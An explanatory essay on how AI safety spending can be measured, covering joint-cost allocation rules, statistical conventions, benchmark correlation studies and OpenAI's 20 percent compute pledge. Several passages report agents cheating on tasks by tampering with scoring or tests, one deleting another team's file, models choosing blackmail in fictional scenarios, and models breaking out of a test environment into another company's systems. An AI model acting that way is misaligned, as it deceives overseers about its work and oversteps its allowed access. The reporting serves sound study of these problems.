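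Other safety research also has two purposes. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for instance to detect deception, but engineers can use the same tools to find out why a model keeps getting dates wrong. Some safety teams try to stop coding agents from cheating, as when an agent edits a test so that broken code passes. An agent that cheats less is easier to trust with important work and is also a better product to sell.

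### One cost, two products

Accountants call this a joint-cost problem. A sheep farmer pays to feed one flock and sells both wool and meat, and nothing about the flock determines how much of the feed was for the wool. The farmer can pick a rule for dividing the bill, but other rules would fit the facts equally well.

Suppose an AI company has a research budget of $1 billion. It spends $60 million on work that is purely for safety and $100 million on a training project that makes its model both safer and more useful. A purely commercial version of the project would have cost $80 million, and a version that delivered only the safety benefits would have cost $50 million. Two separate projects would have cost $130 million, so combining them saved $30 million.

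The extra-cost rule assigns to safety only what it added to the cost of the commercial version, which is $100 million minus $80 million, or $20 million. The stand-alone rule assigns to safety the $50 million it would have cost by itself. Neither rule adds up to the $100 million total when applied to both purposes. Extra costs are $20 million for safety and $50 million for the commercial side, which leaves $30 million unassigned. Stand-alone costs are $50 million and $80 million, which together exceed the total by $30 million.

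The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging each purpose's share of the cost over both orders in which the purposes could be added to the project. If safety is added first, its share is its full cost of $50 million. If the commercial purpose is added first, it takes up $80 million and leaves only $20 million for safety. Safety's average share is therefore $35 million. The commercial share is $80 million if that purpose is added first and $50 million if it is added second, an average of $65 million. The two averages add up to the full $100 million.

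The simplest rule assigns the whole cost to the project's main purpose. Safety spending is then zero if the company calls the project commercial, and the full $100 million if the company calls it safety research.

| Rule | Safety's part of the joint project | All safety spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose is commercial | $0 | $60 million | 6 percent |
| Extra cost | $20 million | $80 million | 8 percent |
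| Shapley value | $35 million | $95 million | 9.5 percent |
| Stand-alone cost | $50 million | $110 million | 11 percent |
| Main purpose is safety | $100 million | $160 million | 16 percent |

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets a certain set of fairness conditions, but people can reasonably reject those conditions. One is that the rule must treat the two purposes alike. A regulator might object that the company would have built the commercial version anyway, so safety deserves credit only for the additional $20 million. Even a rule that divides the full $100 million can give a different split from the Shapley value. For example, dividing the bill in proportion to the stand-alone costs of $50 million and $80 million gives safety $38.5 million.

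Some answers are still easier to defend than others. If neither purpose should pay more than it would have cost alone, safety can pay at most $50 million and the commercial side at most $80 million. Safety's part must then lie between $20 million and $50 million, and the safety share between 8 and 11 percent. The main-purpose rule falls outside that range whichever way the company applies it. Its advantage is that an auditor has to check only one decision, not estimate the cost of two projects that never happened. Anthropic used a version of it when it counted mixed-purpose work as capability in its 2026 estimate. (That its result was also 6 percent is a coincidence.)

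The choice of rule matters more when a company spends more of its budget on joint projects. If the joint project cost $500 million of the same $1 billion budget, and the other costs grew in proportion, the safety share would be 16 percent under the extra-cost rule, 31 percent under the stand-alone rule, and either 6 or 56 percent under the main-purpose rule.

### How official statistics divide mixed work

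Government statisticians have faced similar problems for decades in deciding which spending counts as research and which counts as environmental protection.

Under the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to defining research and development (R&D), work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. An experiment with human feedback can meet all five criteria whether its purpose is safety or sales, so the criteria can't be used to separate safety research from capability research.

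Definitions of R&D can change the total that a safety share is divided by. The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D even when research staff run them. Inventing a new test of a model's dangerous knowledge of biology would probably count, but running the same test on every new model probably wouldn't. Operating a safeguard classifier for customers would be hard to call R&D. A company that includes these costs in its safety spending therefore shouldn't divide by R&D as the OECD defines it.

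The OECD has different rules for different kinds of work with several purposes. A pilot plant counts as R&D while research is its primary purpose, even if the company sells what it makes. Companies should split industrial design between research and production. For the first nuclear power station of a new type, which generates electricity while engineers learn from it, only the additional cost of its experimental features counts. For drug trials, the OECD uses a convention that the first three phases can count as R&D, while the fourth, which takes place after approval, counts only if it leads to a further scientific or technical advance. A convention only has to be clear enough for different countries to apply it in the same way, so nobody had to discover the true boundary.

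European environmental accounts are a closer parallel to safety spending, because they separate one purpose from the rest of a company's business. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, distinguishes between treating pollution after a factory has created it and preventing it at the source. Its *Definitions and guidelines for measurement and reporting of company environmental protection expenditure* (2001) includes in the first category filters and wastewater plants, which a company adds to the end of its process. Their whole cost counts as environmental protection spending because their main purpose is to clean up pollution.

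Prevention is harder because it can be part of the production process. Under the 2001 guidelines, a company counts only the parts of the process whose primary function is environmental protection. It compares them with its normal operations and leaves out anything it would have done regardless of environmental concerns. If it switches to solvent-free paint to reduce pollution, it can report only the additional expense. Eurostat's *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017) has a similar rule for cleaner products, such as mercury-free batteries and low-sulphur fuel. Only their extra cost over equivalent normal products counts.

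A safeguard classifier is like the filter on a factory chimney. It has its own running costs, and a company could report all of them as safety spending. RLHF is more like a cleaner production process, because the same training that makes the product work also makes it safer.

Eurostat also acknowledges that deciding an activity's main purpose is partly subjective, and that the answer can change over time and differ between countries. Its handbook therefore relies mainly on the technical nature of what a company produces, not on stated motives. That would help with the classifier but not much with RLHF, since the same algorithm can train a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe or to write shorter summaries, depending on the comparisons people make between answers. If a fifth of those comparisons concerned harmful requests, a company could count a fifth of the training run as safety.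 But an hour spent comparing two answers about medicine doses would be hard to classify, because the more accurate answer is usually also the safer one.

Statisticians sometimes don't divide a cost by purpose because doing so is too difficult. Eurostat excludes public transport from environmental protection spending, even though it can replace car journeys, because its environmental purpose is too hard to separate from others such as better living conditions and traffic safety.

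### The version nobody builds

The extra-cost rule works for low-sulphur fuel because ordinary fuel has a price to compare it with. For an AI model, the company would need to know the cost of a commercial version with no safety work, which it normally has no reason to build. Moonshot's second version of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed how much the safety cuts had reduced performance, but a company needs to compare spending to work out what safety added to its bill.

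Without a real comparison, the company's staff have to estimate what the commercial version would have cost. In the example, they put it at $80 million. An estimate of $95 million would lower safety's extra cost to $5 million and the safety share to 6.5 percent, while an estimate of $60 million would raise them to $40 million and 10 percent. Both estimates might sound plausible to an outsider, and a company that wanted to look careful would have a reason to choose $60 million.

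The staff would also have to decide what to remove from the imaginary commercial version. If they removed only the comparisons about harmful requests and kept the rest of the human feedback because customers like its effects, the extra cost of safety would be small. If they removed all human feedback, the commercial version might need a far larger model to please customers as much. The InstructGPT results suggest that even a hundred times more parameters might not be enough. The commercial version would then cost more than the joint project, so the extra cost of safety would be negative.

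The definition of a normal product also changes over time. In 2017 no commercial chatbot depended on human feedback, so a company could have counted nearly all of its spending on the method as extra. Once competitors used the method in their chatbots, it became part of the normal product, and much less of the same spending would count. A regulator who applied the rule every year could see a company's safety share fall just because its rivals had adopted the method.

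## Testing whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability

Some researchers have tried to separate safety from capability by looking at results instead of dividing costs. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can improve it without any work aimed at safety, but improving a score that doesn't follow capability probably takes separate work.

### Safety relative to capability

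In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety research should improve safety relative to general capability. They considered capability's overall effect on safety to be mixed, because a more capable model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if misused. A method that raises both a safety score and capability may add nothing to what ordinary progress would have achieved. They loosely described the goal as improving a safety-capabilities ratio, although safety and capability have no common unit.

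They asked researchers to measure how much any new method improves a safety metric and how much it improves standard measures of capability, such as accuracy at labeling photographs. Their example was anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers were generally better at this, but researchers could also improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

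One objection, similar to Christiano's later defense of his work on human feedback, was that researchers can study some safety problems only on more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that the rest of the field would build those models anyway and that safety researchers could use them then, a reply that holds only if the safety research can wait.

### One capability score for many models

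*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which also had Hendrycks as senior author, applied the idea to existing benchmarks. It defines safetywashing as misconstruing techniques as safety research when they don't improve safety disproportionately to a model's other properties. A company would be safetywashing if it trained a bigger model and advertised the resulting rise in a truthfulness score as progress on safety.

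The team first collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as math, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored zero and the spread was the same on all 12. They then used principal component analysis to combine the 12 scores into one, with weights chosen to spread the models out as far as possible. This combined score is called the first principal component. Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so the combined score captured 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models.

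Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 1, or 100 percent, if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near zero if the two orders are unrelated.

An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows the steps:

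| Model | Math | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | −2.12 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.35 | 42 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 0.00 | 38 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 0.35 | 55 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 65 | 2.12 | 70 | 75 |

When there are only two tests and their scores tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. Model A is 1.5 standard deviations below average on both, so its scores add up to −3. Dividing by √2, so that the squared weights add up to 1, gives a component score of −2.12.

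If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

On truthfulness, only B and C are out of order, by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On jailbreak resistance, which is how well a model withstands prompts designed to get around its refusals, the squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation is −0.1. By this method, the truthfulness test mostly measures capability and the jailbreak test measures something else.

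### Which safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are some of the results for chat models, scored so that higher always means safer:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
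|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2 percent |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2 percent |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7 percent |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7 percent |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2 percent |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 percent |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4 percent |
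| Avoiding harm in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9 percent |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8 percent |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5 percent |

The team repeated the comparison with training compute, using estimates for 21 of the 26 models. TruthfulQA's correlation with compute was 83.1 percent, so a company could probably have raised its truthfulness score with a larger training run. The MT-Bench result is directly relevant to training from human feedback.

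ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the flattery test measure how it behaves. A capable model can know what it should do and still not do it. Ren and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation for the different results, but warned against classifying a new benchmark that way without measuring it.

The study counts the weapons benchmark as resistant to safetywashing because training a bigger model worsens the score. But capability predicts that score about as well as it predicts the ETHICS score, only in the opposite direction. To improve it, a company has to act deliberately, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did for hacking. That work is easier to identify as safety work than an improvement in truthfulness would be.

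The choice of metric can also reverse the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, it is right about 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had only a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time gets a Brier score of 0.24, while a model that is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time gets a better score of 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero.

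A benchmark's creators can't always prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions and, for comparison, a second set whose answers are in the text. Scores on the second set had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety metric.

### What a correlation can't settle

A high correlation is a good reason to doubt a company that cites a rising score as evidence of safety spending, but it doesn't show that work on the problem was worthless. Suppose each of the five developers in the example ran a project that added 10 points to its model's truthfulness score. The order of the models and the correlation of 0.9 would stay the same, even though dedicated work had raised every score.

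The correlation may even be partly a result of safety spending. Companies that can afford the largest training runs can also afford larger safety teams, so their models may score well for both reasons. Ren and colleagues describe how it could also happen if everyone adopts a robustness technique that works better on more capable models, because robustness will then start to correlate with capability. In that case they would move researchers to other problems, which makes sense for future budgets, but the earlier spending would still have been safety spending.

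Comparing models also differs from testing a single project. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on one model. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, has a similar problem. Researchers use it to study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Smarter models answer more of the questions, but that doesn't show whether a supervision method works. Ren and colleagues reply that current oversight evaluations don't separate the model's ability from the effect of the supervision method. This is a fair criticism of the evaluations, but a weak reason to count all oversight research as capability work.

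A low correlation with capability proves little on its own, since a benchmark scored at random would have one too. Some scores can also rise without any improvement in safety or capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

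The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed are more useful for budgeting than correlations across models. A company would need to train the same model with and without a project's method and compare the two versions on both safety and capability. That could show what the project achieved, but the company would still need a rule for dividing the project's cost if both scores rose.

### Newer tests of the same idea

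The largest follow-up supports the 2024 result but complicates it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

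One question in the bias benchmark BBQ mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

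Not every safety benchmark followed capability. OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusal, correlated much less strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests of needless refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer who raises one safety score can lower another.

Desai and colleagues also found that the way a test is graded can affect how models rank more than its subject does. Tests in which a language model grades free-form answers ranked models similarly, even when the tests were meant to measure different things. A high correlation between a safety test and a capability test could therefore come partly from a shared format.

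Safety scores don't combine into one number as neatly as capability scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation in scores, and three factors explained 77 percent. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed the 2024 data and found that many of the benchmarks that didn't correlate with capability also correlated little with one another, although three jailbreak tests agreed closely. A company that spends heavily on resisting jailbreaks may therefore show no improvement on tests of flattery or calibration.

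The correlations can also change when researchers add more models. Across Wang and colleagues' first nine models, the ability to recognize harmless agent behavior had a 0.85 correlation with general knowledge, but across 20 models the correlation was 0.16. In a sample of seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless behavior also seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, but this pattern disappeared when the sample grew to 18. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a better sample than seven, but a regulator still shouldn't classify a benchmark with a 39 percent capability correlation as safety and one with 41 percent as capability.

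Some newer evidence suggests that capability makes certain problems worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found several whose developers reported that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. This evidence is preliminary, and the review didn't check the results independently. In Wang and colleagues' original set of 21 models, more capable models were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger set of 40 models.

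Wang and colleagues also compared models from different companies. Amazon's Nova-Lite and Mistral-Large had similar published scores on GPQA, 42.0 and 44.0 percent, but scored 0.76 and 0.24 for safety on a test of harmful tasks, where 1 is safest. Across the larger set, models with similar capability often differed in safety depending on which company made them. Among models from the same company, capability and safety were almost unrelated on average. One would expect this if companies' training choices affect safety, though each company contributed only a few models. The safety test also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the tasks.

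### Cheating rates and safety budgets

More recent models show an even larger spread. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish the job. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

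OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash.

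Developers can evidently build agents that rarely cheat, and some companies have released agents that often do. A buyer or regulator can use that information without knowing anyone's budget. But the variation in cheating rates doesn't show that cheating is independent of capability. The models with the lowest rates are also among the most capable, and someone would have to calculate the rank correlation across all 20 models to find out how much of the variation capability explains.

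The rates also depend heavily on the test. Earlier in 2026, the evaluation organization METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of task attempts in an early version of one coding test, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it tested on hacking tasks cheated (Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its scores harder to inflate but harder for outsiders to check.

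Even a real reduction in cheating may cost very little. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and added instructions not to cheat. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more when told not to cheat. Writing a few sentences costs almost nothing compared with retraining a model, yet the improvement was larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

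A company's safety share couldn't explain all of the differences, because models from the same company also differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice the rate of Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind released both within a week of each other in November 2026, presumably with the same annual safety budget.

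## Calls for a third of research budgets and OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of compute

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, joined 22 other experts in calling on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They published the call a week before an international AI safety summit in the UK, and a later version appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. On October 31, 2023, a second group of scientists, which had met near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, also asked for a third. Six people put their names to both documents.

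Three months earlier, OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its compute to one safety problem. The pledge came with conditions that many people left out when they repeated the figure.

### Two wordings of one third

In the *Science* version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) ask large technology companies and public funders to put the money toward a list of research problems and toward "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list is the closest they come to defining safety research. Its nine areas include interpretability, robustness in new situations, tests for dangerous capabilities and defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The list also includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect.

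An auditor could use such a list to classify some spending, but not all of it. Tests for dangerous capabilities include measuring how well a model makes and carries out long plans, which a company that sells AI agents would want to know anyway. The money can also go to anything else that ensures safety and ethical use, and the paper doesn't define the limits of that category, so a company could probably count a fairness review of a hiring tool.

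The other group's statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), asks leading developers to commit at least "one third of their AI R&D on AI safety". It doesn't mention ethical use or list topics, but it says that advanced systems must be aligned with their designers' intent, robust, and under sufficient human control. The Chinese text instead asks for a third of R&D funds for AI safety *research*. A company could argue that the English wording covers the cost of running a safeguard classifier for its customers, but the Chinese wording probably doesn't cover it.

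Neither document explains why the share should be a third. Bengio and colleagues argue that these problems need dedicated work because developers can't solve them just by training bigger models, and they are unlikely to disappear as models improve. They add that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. These are reasons to spend much more, but they would support a fifth or a half equally well. Benchmark evidence only partly supports the case for dedicated work, since scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the *Safetywashing* study closely followed capability. Bengio and colleagues accept that some aspects of robustness improve with scale.

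The paper's only indication of the size of capability funding is a remark that a third is "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If capability research received the rest of the budget, it would get twice as much as safety. The two could be equal only if another third went to something that was neither, and the paper doesn't name such a category. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, notes that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

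Hinton later asked for a share of compute rather than of the budget. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he suggested that companies devote 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to safety research, so that researchers could run many experiments while AI is still slightly less smart than people. A year later he said "like a third". These shares of compute can't be directly compared with a third of R&D spending, because research budgets also pay for staff.

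### How companies answered

Companies mostly argued about regulation in general and said little about the figure. According to VOA's *Governments, Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Top Researchers Say*, some companies objected to high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both documents, called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies. VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thought current risks didn't call for such urgent measures.

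For its 2025 interview *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, CBS News asked the AI labs it had mentioned how much of their compute went to safety research. The labs said that safety was important, but none gave a number.

### What a third would cost Anthropic

A third of Anthropic's 2025 research compute would have been about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's cost estimates. If "AI R&D" also includes staff and the other costs that Epoch AI couldn't separate from them, a third would have been about $2.3 billion. The right figure is probably in between, since some of the staff must work in sales or administration. For a large company such as Alphabet, even the total from which to take a third is unclear, because someone would first have to separate AI research from the rest of its R&D.

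If Anthropic had spent 6 percent of its 2025 research compute on safety, the share it estimated in 2026, that would have been about $250 million. To reach a third within the same budget, it would have had to move about $1.1 billion from capability research, a 29 percent cut. If it had instead kept capability research intact and bought more chips for safety, it would have needed another $1.7 billion of compute, because the total would have grown along with the safety part. That would have raised its research compute bill by 41 percent. Both plans meet the target, but only the first slows capability research, and neither group of scientists specified which they wanted.

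Relabeling is much easier. A company with one large mixed-purpose training project, like the one in the earlier joint-cost example, could raise its reported safety share from far below a third to far above it by calling the project safety research, without reallocating any chips.

### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback. The team aimed to work out within four years how to get AI systems to follow human intent even when they are much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at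 Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The phrase "secured to date" limits the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases don't count. "Secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, so outsiders can't tell how large the starting amount was. Some news reports blurred this cutoff almost immediately. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes it sound as if later purchases counted.

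OpenAI pledged the compute "over the next four years," which set an end date of July 2027 but no schedule. One person familiar with the team's work said that nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The pledge could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

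OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, which is narrower than safety. It said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse and bias, so training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests shouldn't count toward the pledge. But the pledge wasn't clearly limited to the Superalignment team. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its main bet on basic research and said many teams would contribute, including by scaling up new methods for deployment.

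OpenAI also didn't say whether it was counting chips, chip-hours or money.

### What a fixed stock is worth in a growing company

Because of the words "to date", the pledge could amount to far less than 20 percent of the compute that a fast-growing company uses. Suppose the July 2023 stock can supply one unit of compute a year, and OpenAI's total compute triples every year. The company then uses 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in the four years, or 40 in total. Twenty percent of the starting stock supplies 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 units over four years, which is 2 percent of the total.

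| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of all compute, including later purchases | 8.0 | 20 percent |
| 20 percent of the starting stock in each year | 0.8 | 2 percent |
| 5 percent of the starting stock in each year | 0.2 | 0.5 percent |

Alignment gets forty times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. If it gets 0.2 units a year, its share falls from 20 percent in the first year to 6.7 percent in the second and 0.7 percent in the fourth.

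Waiting also makes the pledge easier to keep. A company that gave alignment no compute for three years could supply all 0.8 units in the fourth with 3 percent of that year's compute, the equivalent of using all its chips on alignment for about eleven days.

Tripling is an assumption, but it is close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3 times a year in November 2026, and Anthropic's at 4 times. Compute has probably grown faster than spending, because a dollar buys more computation as chips improve. Bengio and colleagues cited a rate of 1.4 times a year for that improvement. Combined with tripled spending, it would make compute grow 4.2 times a year and reduce the pledge to 0.8 percent of the four-year total. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since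 2024. At that rate, the pledge would be 3.2 percent of the total. None of these estimates measures OpenAI's own chips since July 2023, but under all of them the pledge is far below 20 percent of the total.

*The New Yorker* later reported that the compute OpenAI pledged was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which would be at least $40 million for each member of a team of 25.

### What happened to the compute

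The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research efforts. About 25 people remained on the team at the time.

Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four days after he resigned, Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, citing six people familiar with the team. It got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, managers usually refused. Five of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said it had existed from the start. All six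 spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on future ones. That strategy is defensible, but it changes what the money is for. The 2023 pledge was for work on systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI had said would be in addition to safety work on its current products.

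In a letter of July 22, 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what share it was dedicating (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their question left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date" and referred to safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. The pledge they described would have been far more expensive if it covered later purchases, but easier to meet with ordinary safety work.

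In a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI answered that it was keeping its promise and would continue to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). It added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one particular team. Because OpenAI answered yes, it didn't need to answer the follow-up question about its actual share.

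In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published more detailed figures in a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

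### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

The reported 1 to 2 percent and the 2 percent in the worked example cover different periods. The 2 percent is an average over four years of rapid growth, while the team existed for only about the first ten months. The reported share is much lower than it would have been if OpenAI had given alignment a fifth of the starting stock of compute from the beginning. In that case, alignment's share would have started at 20 percent and stayed above 6 percent for as long as the team existed, even with compute tripling every year.

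OpenAI's best defense is that it still has until July 2027. Its original plan gives some support for using most of the compute late. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute, so the team might have had little use for a fifth of the chips early on. But this doesn't explain why managers refused compute the team asked for, or why Murati would have called the commitment unrealistic. The complaint about old chips is weaker evidence of a breach, because a pledge tied to the 2023 stock could be met with 2023 chips.

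Other teams' work on superintelligence alignment could also count toward OpenAI's pledge, but outsiders have no figures to check whether that work used enough compute. If the company counts all safety work, as its letter to the senators implies, it may well have met the 20 percent already, but that is a much easier goal than the original one. The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI didn't give the Superalignment team what the team expected. It doesn't establish that the company broke the literal terms of the pledge, which are loose enough that it may never be possible to tell.

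The reorganization made the spending harder to trace. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* defends the new structure but acknowledges that critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside model developers may find it easier to get their methods into products. But while a company can count a separate team's compute fairly easily, it has to classify work spread across many teams job by job. Tech Brew quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which doesn't clarify which work should count as safety.

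### A different 20 percent

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. Monitoring the company's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). OpenAI increased this monitoring after its models broke out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. An unreleased model, Astra, had also done well enough on hacking tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a critical level of risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the company's response.

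If the covered work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute before the change, monitoring it would take only about 2 percent of the company's new total, not 20 percent. Monitoring also isn't clearly research, although a company could report its cost separately, as it could for a safeguard classifier. Counting monitoring toward the 2023 pledge would be harder to justify unless it also helped solve the problem of aligning systems much smarter than people.

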